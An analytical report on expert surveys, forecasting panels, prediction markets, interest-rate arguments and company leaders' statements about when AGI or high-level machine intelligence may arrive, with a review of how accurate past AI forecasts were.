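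Two checks suggest the 2023 shift in forecasts was real. Grace and colleagues tested it among people who had received the fixed-probabilities form and found it statistically significant (p = 0.0001). Adding four venues that year could have changed the mix of views, but respondents from the original two conferences answered much like everyone else.

The forecast date is much less certain than the direction in which forecasts are moving. In 2023, people who received the fixed-probabilities form gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while people who received the fixed-years form gave it the same chance within 34 years. The team had assigned the forms at random, so the wording must account for nearly all of the difference. The published year of 2047 combines the two results, roughly 2040 and 2057. The 17-year gap between them is wider than the much-discussed shift from 2022 to 2023.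 A change between rounds is easier to trust because each round uses the same two forms, and any bias they introduce is probably similar every time.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence came forward by about 13 years, while the dates for 32 specific, nearer-term tasks included in both surveys, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions, came forward by only one year on average. Respondents may have concluded that progress would be faster after those tasks were achieved, or they may hold their views about distant events so loosely that a year of exciting news can change them a lot.

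### Why asking about occupations adds decades

Respondents expected full automation of labor (FAOL) to come later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is strange because FAOL should, if anything, come first. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the two questions, so the gap must come from the questions themselves and not from one group being more optimistic.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the FAOL dates are later than the HLMI dates, but they mention several differences between the questions. Before answering about FAOL, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and give a date for it. The HLMI group did neither. This exercise seems a likely cause of the later dates, because "all occupations" includes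 the one that is hardest to automate, and the FAOL group had just thought about it. If so, the later date deserves some weight, because "every task" also includes the hardest task, which the HLMI group may have overlooked.

A third estimate in the 2023 survey supports the earlier date. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median wait of 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But researchers in translation or image recognition know about their own fields, and their estimates have little bearing on when a robot could do physical work such as rewiring an old house.

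The HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed, while the FAOL question did not. That difference should push FAOL later, but its effect would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Suppose respondents thought HLMI had an 80% chance of being feasible by 2116 if nothing interrupted research. To bring this down to the 50% they gave FAOL, they would need to expect a 37.5% chance of an interruption that prevented HLMI throughout that period.

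Some respondents may also have considered adoption when answering the FAOL question, although both questions included an instruction not to. The word "labor" may have made this easier, since people are used to hearing about automation's effects on employment.

Readers can use both questions, since there is no way to choose between them. Adamczewski pools the answers to both and shows the spread of individual opinion instead of a single average curve. In his analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Newspapers that report only that researchers expect human-level AI by the 2040s are relying on the HLMI question, usually without mentioning the other one.

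### What the dates assume about the world

The condition in the HLMI question is that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The 2042 date therefore leaves out much of what could stop AGI, such as a world war, a pandemic that closed laboratories for years, or a treaty banning the training of larger models. It reflects how hard respondents think the remaining technical problems are, so anyone planning for the future also needs to know how likely those interruptions are.

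The correction is simple once one has a figure for them. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a major disruption before 2042, and that HLMI would still have a 10% chance of arriving by then if one occurred. The overall chance of HLMI by 2042 is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

or 42% instead of 50%. The two new numbers are invented, and the survey can't supply them. Any estimate of public access that starts from an HLMI date needs this adjustment before it gets to the question of whether the developer would release the system.

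It is also unclear what respondents counted as a disruption. A global ban presumably qualifies, but a collapse in investment or a licensing law that delayed each new model by six months might not, although either would slow research. Some respondents may have accounted for ordinary regulation when estimating dates, while others did not.

About a third of the AI researchers surveyed would welcome slower progress, which could delay HLMI past the dates researchers forecast. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one, according to Portfolio. The share who chose "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year. These answers don't show how many researchers expect a deliberate slowdown.

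### Who answers, and how far they disagree

About 10% of the invitations in the 2024 round led to a reply, down from 15% in 2023 and 17% in 2022. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply differ from those who don't, but the bias can then be large. For example, if the 10% who replied gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and the other 90% would have given it 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 32%.

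A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may not have opened the 2023 survey. Grace reasonably replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95% of the people who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Her team also looked up details of many non-respondents. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier. Women, who were about a tenth of those invited, responded at about two-thirds of the average rate.

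These checks make a serious bias from known groups unlikely, but they can't show whether researchers who find long-range forecasting silly were less likely to respond than others with the same job, country and sex.

Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. It also means that the great majority were giving a fairly quick opinion on something outside their daily work. A researcher who has spent years making image classifiers more accurate has had no particular practice at predicting when a technology that doesn't exist will arrive.

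According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably also under-represents people from the companies that build the most capable models, because these companies have been publishing less in the venues from which it draws its list. This matters more for AGI than for most subjects. Staff at those companies can use models before release, and they know which experiments have recently succeeded or failed. They also often own shares whose value depends on AGI arriving soon. Including more of them would make the average forecast better informed but might also bias it, so it is hard to say how much closer to the truth the new date would be.

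The 2024 answers were also 21 months old when they were published, and the respondents had not seen GPT-5 or any of the models that later scored well on the second and third versions of ARC-AGI. If the trend of the previous two rounds had continued, a survey now would give an earlier year than 2042. But that trend is an unreliable guide, because the dates barely moved between 2016 and 2022 and could stall again.

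Disagreement among individuals is a more basic limit than any of these. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Most of these people must be badly wrong, but their average could still be accurate, because independent errors tend to cancel in a large group. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the experts share, however, and the 17-year effect of changing the form of the question is direct evidence of one. Grace herself recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

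### Other polls

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance was around 2040 to 2050. That is earlier than the 2061 AI Impacts found in 2016, but Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI was much easier to meet. They also chose which groups to survey, whereas AI Impacts writes to everyone who has published in the venues it covers.

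The survey let respondents answer "never", and 16.5% did so when asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 90% likely. This figure doesn't measure how many thought HLMI impossible, because someone who thought its chance would never rise above 80% would also answer "never".

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues collected forecasts from 296 researchers who had presented at NeurIPS or ICML. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively being able to do almost all economically relevant tasks, which is a little less than AI Impacts requires. The researchers as a group gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060, a date between the results of AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. Zhang and colleagues also contacted some of the people who had answered in 2016, apparently the first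 time anyone had asked the same group twice for forecasts of AI progress. Their survey adds to the evidence that opinion in the field was stable until 2022.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about methods rather than dates in the poll for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 experienced researchers prepared the report, and 475 people took part in the poll, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Most respondents (76%) thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About 60% thought at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they work with explicit rules and facts.

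*Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025), an AFP report in The Star, contrasted the poll with the predictions of company leaders. The two conflict less than the headline suggests, because respondents who answered "unlikely" were judging only one route to AGI. A researcher who thinks scaling alone will fail can also think that somebody will invent the missing part by 2035. The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since the poll. Someone who answered in late 2024 may have been thinking of larger language models trained on more text, while a developer today would include long training on computer tasks and software that manages the model's memory.

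The newest poll, by the news site Cybernews, is much smaller. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian technology site Playtech. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained to do. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only four people (3.9%) said it cannot be achieved.

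Two-thirds of this group expected AGI by 2031 or thought it had arrived, yet 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 of the 103 must have given both answers. Those answers are consistent only if they expect the breakthrough by 2031 or believe it has already happened. Another 19.4% thought present methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

The poll is weak evidence for any particular date. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the poll's definition of AGI is far easier to meet than that of HLMI. Still, most researchers in both this poll and the AAAI poll thought that present methods fall short, and in the later one most also expected AGI within five years or thought it was already here. Researchers can evidently doubt today's methods without expecting AGI to be far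 off.

### No answers about public access

No published result from these surveys gives a date by which the public could use general AI, or the chance that they ever will. AI Impacts deliberately leaves access out of its questions. It counts a task on its list as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, and it tells respondents to ignore whether the laboratory would choose to. The HLMI question also leaves access out, by telling respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption.

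The survey questions closest to public access are about who benefits from AI. In 2023, 71% of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' question about possible harms said there should be substantial or extreme concern about AI worsening inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain people. In the Cybernews poll, 28.2% chose structural effects as the main risk, a category that includes the concentration of power in a few companies, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida whom Cybernews interviewed alongside the poll, worried that productivity gains might go only to organisations that can afford the most advanced models.

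One can't infer the probability of release from these concerns. A researcher might be very worried about inequality because she expects companies to keep AGI to themselves, or because she expects them to sell it to the public at a price most people can't afford.

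## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms, markets and company leaders

Most researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave quick opinions on a question they had seldom thought about. Other forecasts come from people who have more practice at forecasting, have money at stake, or can see what the leading companies are building. These forecasts differ by decades. In 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2032, the answers of a large expert panel implied a 50% chance only by the late 2050s, and the heads of several AI companies named years before 2030.

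### The LEAP panel

The LEAP panel surveys the same people every month. Its expert group has 339 members (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). At the start, 119 worked on AI policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Sarma and colleagues think repeated polling may help separate real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

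Panelists' views have changed modestly so far. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked them in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale where credit cards are 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both rounds, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

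In the spring round, LEAP's eighth, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists estimated the chance that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. LEAP's definition counts only systems that are for sale. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming the panel does agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

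Multiplying each conditional chance by 0.8 gives a rough overall chance:

| By the year | Chance, if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance passes 50% when the conditional chance passes 62.5%. If the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, that would happen around 2057.

These products are only approximate, because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, and a different person may be in the middle for each. Suppose one of three panelists, Dana, gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, an 80% chance of arriving by 2050. Eli's figures are 80% and 20%, and Fay's are 50% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own overall chances for 2050 are 76%, 16% and 25%, so the median is 25%. Multiplying the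 medians would be exact if ranking the panelists by how likely they thought AGI was gave the same order as ranking them by how early they expected it. The actual panelists probably tend toward this pattern, so 40% may not be far off, but checking would require their individual answers.

The range from 2039 to 2065 is also narrower than the panel's uncertainty, because it covers only a typical expert's uncertainty. Tetlock and Karger attribute about half of the variation in LEAP's earlier forecasts to experts' uncertainty about their own answers and half to disagreement between experts.

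In the same round, experts gave an average 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at level 9 or 10, comparable to agriculture or greater, but the median expert's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. A minority with very high estimates could have raised the average. Some experts may also expect enormous effects from systems that don't meet LEAP's strict definition of AGI, for instance because they fail in a few occupations or cost too much to run.

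The panel's short-range forecasts were cautious too. All three groups expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person three to four hours. METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which describes an earlier round, concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress on benchmarks. If experts also underestimate progress towards AGI, their dates for it are too late, though a benchmark of software tasks covers a small part of what LEAP's definition requires.

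### Forecasting what a panel will say

A different question first led critics to object that LEAP was asking what panelists would say instead of what would happen. In LEAP's first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress through the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would, at that point, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

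Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that a share of votes isn't a probability. If a survey asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted, someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer about 100%, since nearly all volcanologists would notice one. Someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer about 0%, so neither answer is close to the probability the person giving it believes.

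Asking for the probability that *most* panelists will choose "rapid" would remove that problem but not a second one, which the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through with numbers. Take a respondent who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, but would also have a 20% chance of choosing "rapid" when progress had been slower. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

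0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

or 36%, well above the 23% she believes. Nor is it clear which question people answered. The description of the three scenarios ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading what it asked for.

The institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the method by saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has advanced, so it needs a vote or something like it to score forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's authors, added that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what the other panelists will conclude. titotal replies that a 50% answer might come from someone who trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or from someone who thinks the panel votes at random. He would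 ask forecasters for their own probability as well as their forecast of the vote.

The 2026 AGI question asks for a probability, so the volcano problem doesn't affect it, but the panel could still be wrong about whether AGI exists. If a panelist thinks LEAP's members would recognise AGI 90% of the time and falsely announce it 10% of the time when it doesn't exist, an answer of 80% means she gives AGI an 87.5% chance. An answer of 20% means she gives it 12.5%. The wording could therefore make AGI look too unlikely by 2100 and too likely by 2039. But a panel that was wrong at first would have decades to correct itself, so the bigger effect may be on the date, because experts could argue for years over a system that was already on sale.

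The need to score forecasts is also a weaker defence here, because the institute plans to run LEAP only until 2028. Unless AGI arrives by then, there will be no panel to vote on whether it has.

### Metaculus moves in both directions

Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously, and those for its two main questions about general AI have changed a lot. The easier question is Anthony's, about "weakly general" AI, and the harder one also requires a robot to assemble a model car. The table gives the median dates in copies of the two questions from different months.

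| Month of the copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The March 2026 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, and the July figures from Metaculus' own list of questions.

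In 2020 the median for the harder question was about 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. By early 2025 it was five years away. The median date then moved more than three years later in eight months, and has since moved slightly earlier. The spread is wide throughout. In Metaculus's August 2025 copy, the middle half of the forecast ran from November 2027 to December 2041.

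In December 2024, the median forecast on Anthony's easier question was two years away. Nineteen months later it was still two years away, although AI models had improved enormously at mathematics and software. Forecasters may have become more sceptical. They may also doubt that anyone will soon run the whole set of tests on a single system, as the question requires. In that case, part of the remaining wait is for the testing, and the median date of August 2028 shouldn't be read as the date when AI becomes "weakly general".

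80,000 Hours argues that the harder question is too strict in requiring a robot, because a system could do every remote job and still fail to assemble the car. It also considers the question too lenient, because it does not require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. Forecasts also depend on who makes them, even when the definition stays the same. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of meeting the Metaculus criteria by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters with much more interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and probably explains some of the difference, but people with a strong interest in AI also tend to give earlier dates, and Metaculus attracts such people.

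None of these questions is about when the public could use general AI. Manifold's copy of the harder question, on which users bet play money, has an expected date in 2036, but it too requires only a public announcement. LEAP's date is about 25 years later than the Metaculus date. LEAP's definition requires a system that is on sale, but the gap doesn't measure the wait for release, because the two definitions also differ on robots, running costs and the range of occupations. Isolating the effect of release would require asking the same people when a system will first exist and when anyone will be able to buy it.

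### Bets on AGI

A prediction market contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of around 40%. In January 2026, traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, and traders on Polymarket put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 9%, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The two prices needn't conflict, since the deadlines are years apart. Readers need to know each market's rules for deciding whether AGI has arrived to interpret either figure, because traders have to predict how the exchange will apply those rules.

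Long waits also distort prices. If an exchange pays no interest and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in four years is worth 85 cents today even if the event is certain. A price of 40 cents would then correspond to a probability of about 47%.

### What interest rates could reveal

The bond market is far larger than any betting exchange, and its prices may contain indirect evidence about AI. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would already be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon.

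Their argument works for both good and bad outcomes. People who expect to be far richer in 15 years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so rates rise. A standard formula combines the two effects:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner. The expected yearly growth in consumption per person is g, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. The yearly chance of extinction is δ. With γ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would raise the interest rate by eight percentage points.

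Investors who are unsure about AI would demand much less. Suppose they think there is a probability p that an extra dollar will be worth almost nothing to them when a bond pays out in T years, because they will be either extremely rich or dead. The bond's yearly return has to rise by about −ln(1 − p)/T to compensate. For a ten-year bond, a 50% chance adds about seven percentage points and a 20% chance adds about two. For a 30-year bond, a 20% chance adds only 0.7 points, which would be hard to detect.

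Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5% at the start of 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their case, and about 2% for much of 2024 and 2025. If growing belief in transformative AI explained the whole increase, it would correspond under the formula to about a 5% chance of transformative AI within ten years. Government borrowing or central-bank policy could explain the increase just as well. Either way, yields this low are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief among investors that explosive growth or extinction is likely within a decade.

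Investors could be wrong. Most of them may never have considered the question, and the few who have can't easily correct the price. Betting on higher rates ties up money for years, and someone who expects extinction doesn't expect to live to spend the profits. Expectations about AI could also lower rates, since workers who fear losing their wages to machines have a reason to save more.

Investors might also expect AGI but not explosive growth. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a post on an investment blog, summarizes a 2026 survey in which Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to assume rapid progress towards something like AGI by 2030. Only the AI industry specialists expected economic growth above 4% a year under that assumption. Growth of 4% instead of 2% would add about two percentage points to real interest rates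 if investors were certain of it, and a fraction of that if they weren't. Low rates are therefore much better evidence against an imminent economic explosion than against AGI. They are even less informative about a system that its developer keeps to itself, because the argument from interest rates depends on how much richer savers expect to become.

### The dates company leaders give

The earliest dates come from the people who run AI companies, though they are not all predicting the same thing.

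| Who and when | Date | What he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI, January 2026 | By the end of 2026 | AGI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, January 2026 | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 | AGI |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI, February 2026 | Within 12 to 18 months | Human-level performance on most professional tasks |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, November 2026 | More likely than not before 2028 | "Minimal AGI" |
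| Sam Altman, OpenAI, October 2025 | By 2028 | A "legitimate AI researcher" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | AGI |

TechBullion reports the statements by Musk, Amodei and Suleyman. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis gave his date to *The Wall Street Journal Magazine*. He has described AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities people have. Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, but need not match the most gifted. Hassabis and Legg, who are leaders of the same company, can therefore give different dates without disagreeing. In January 2025, Amodei predicted that AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" would arrive in 2026 or 2027. If he still has that in mind, his standard is higher than either of theirs.

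Altman also said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. OpenAI has since put more emphasis on automating its own research and set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. Such a system would be useful to OpenAI even if the company never sold it. More generally, these leaders give dates by which they expect a system to exist, without promising to sell it.

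A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that technology executives keep revising their dates so that AGI always stays the same distance away. Musk's record fits this, as he predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026, and most recently by the end of 2026. Hassabis, however, has moved his date earlier. In December 2025 he thought AGI was five to ten years off, which meant 2030 at the earliest. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or a little sooner, and by October of that year he was suggesting 2028 or 2029.

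Commercial interest is an obvious reason to distrust company leaders' forecasts, because a company that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing can raise the money more easily if investors think AGI is near. The leaders are also a selected group, since people who thought AGI was a century away were unlikely to found companies to build it. Leaders can also have motives other than money. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously.

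However, company leaders see results before anyone else does, so 80,000 Hours gives their forecasts some weight. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over the previous 18 months these leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate AI progress, and only by a little.

If inside knowledge were the main reason for the company leaders' early dates, one might expect other people in the industry to share them. But in LEAP's first three rounds, industry experts' forecasts barely differed from those of economists, computer scientists and policy specialists. About 8% of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. This is weaker evidence against the leaders than it looks, because only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies, and fewer still would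 have seen the newest unreleased models.

Inside knowledge also helps more with short-term predictions than with long-term ones. A company's staff may already be testing the model it will sell in six months, but an executive predicting what a 2029 model will do has to extrapolate, as any outsider would, because nobody has trained it yet. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months. That forecast therefore deserves more weight than his date for AGI.

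Even claims about the present need checking. That same month, according to Observer, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. In June, Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at over 80%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the report's figure allows for much more human work than the executive's.

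## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet tell whether the people who forecast AGI are well calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and the outcome of a prediction of AGI by 2047 won't be known for years. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of such outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts that can already be checked include AGI predictions whose dates have passed and predictions of smaller things, such as test scores and company revenue, that have since been measured.

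Old predictions of AGI are a biased sample. AGI doesn't exist yet on any strict definition, so every prediction whose date has passed was too early. If someone predicted in 1970 that AGI would take 200 years, we can't yet say they were wrong.

### Ninety-five public predictions

Much of the evidence that AGI is always predicted to be about 20 years away comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, and collected 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint when someone gave a range, and the year itself when someone gave it a 50% chance. He had to use his judgement for phrases like "within thirty years", which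 could mean a range or an end date.

Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 34% put AGI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage, and that recent predictions probably contained the same errors as the failed ones. This fits psychologists' finding that expertise helps most in repeated tasks with quick feedback, since most people who predict AGI get no feedback. They found no support for the popular theory that people expect AGI just before they die. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

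Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and others was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at a prediction, where "expert authority" was one possible answer. Ray Kurzweil and at least four others were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

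Armstrong found that predictions differed when he compared them by the predictors' actual fields. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions placed it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. This doesn't show which group is more accurate, since people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it.

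AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why the similarity between failed predictions and the rest is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that in 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predicted AGI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, the failed predictions would be the 10-year ones from 1990 and 2000 and the 20-year ones from 1990. Two-thirds of the failures would be 10-year predictions, compared with one-third of all predictions, even though the mix was the same each year. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set, and if they don't, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

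AI Impacts also compared predictions made before and after 2000, and found that both groups put AGI a similar number of years away. Even careful forecasters can produce this pattern. Someone who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always put the 50% point about 23 years ahead. But keeping the chance at 3% would mean that the passing years had taught her nothing about how close AGI was.

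AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 public predictions of when AGI will arrive, after AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and added a few missing ones. It estimates that people who volunteer a date in public give one roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. All six predictions from before 1980 put AGI less than 30 years away. But when Donald Michie surveyed 63 computer scientists in the early 1970s, the median answer was 50 years, although he seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50. The field's early reputation for overconfidence may come largely from the people who chose to make public predictions.

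### Test scores that came sooner than expected

Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. One asked when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

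Three other questions were about scores on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY tests. Superforecasters gave the results that occurred probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while specialists gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. If the four results had been unrelated, the probability of all four occurring would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists'. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so it is fairer to count them as one misjudgment by each group than as four separate errors.

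These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the median specialist expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a formula that just extended the existing trend.

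People who follow AI closely were better at predicting AI systems' test scores. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The table shows some of the results from *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI trends.

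| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
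| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because they started from an out-of-date figure. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold. Many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because evidence that a model is good at hacking invites scrutiny, but companies were less reluctant to report them than expected.

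Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He has since scored a wider range of forecasters, including himself, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most, and that AI experts had come closer but had still expected slower progress than occurred.

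Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, forecast in August 2025 that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average panelist's forecast, but the best model had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

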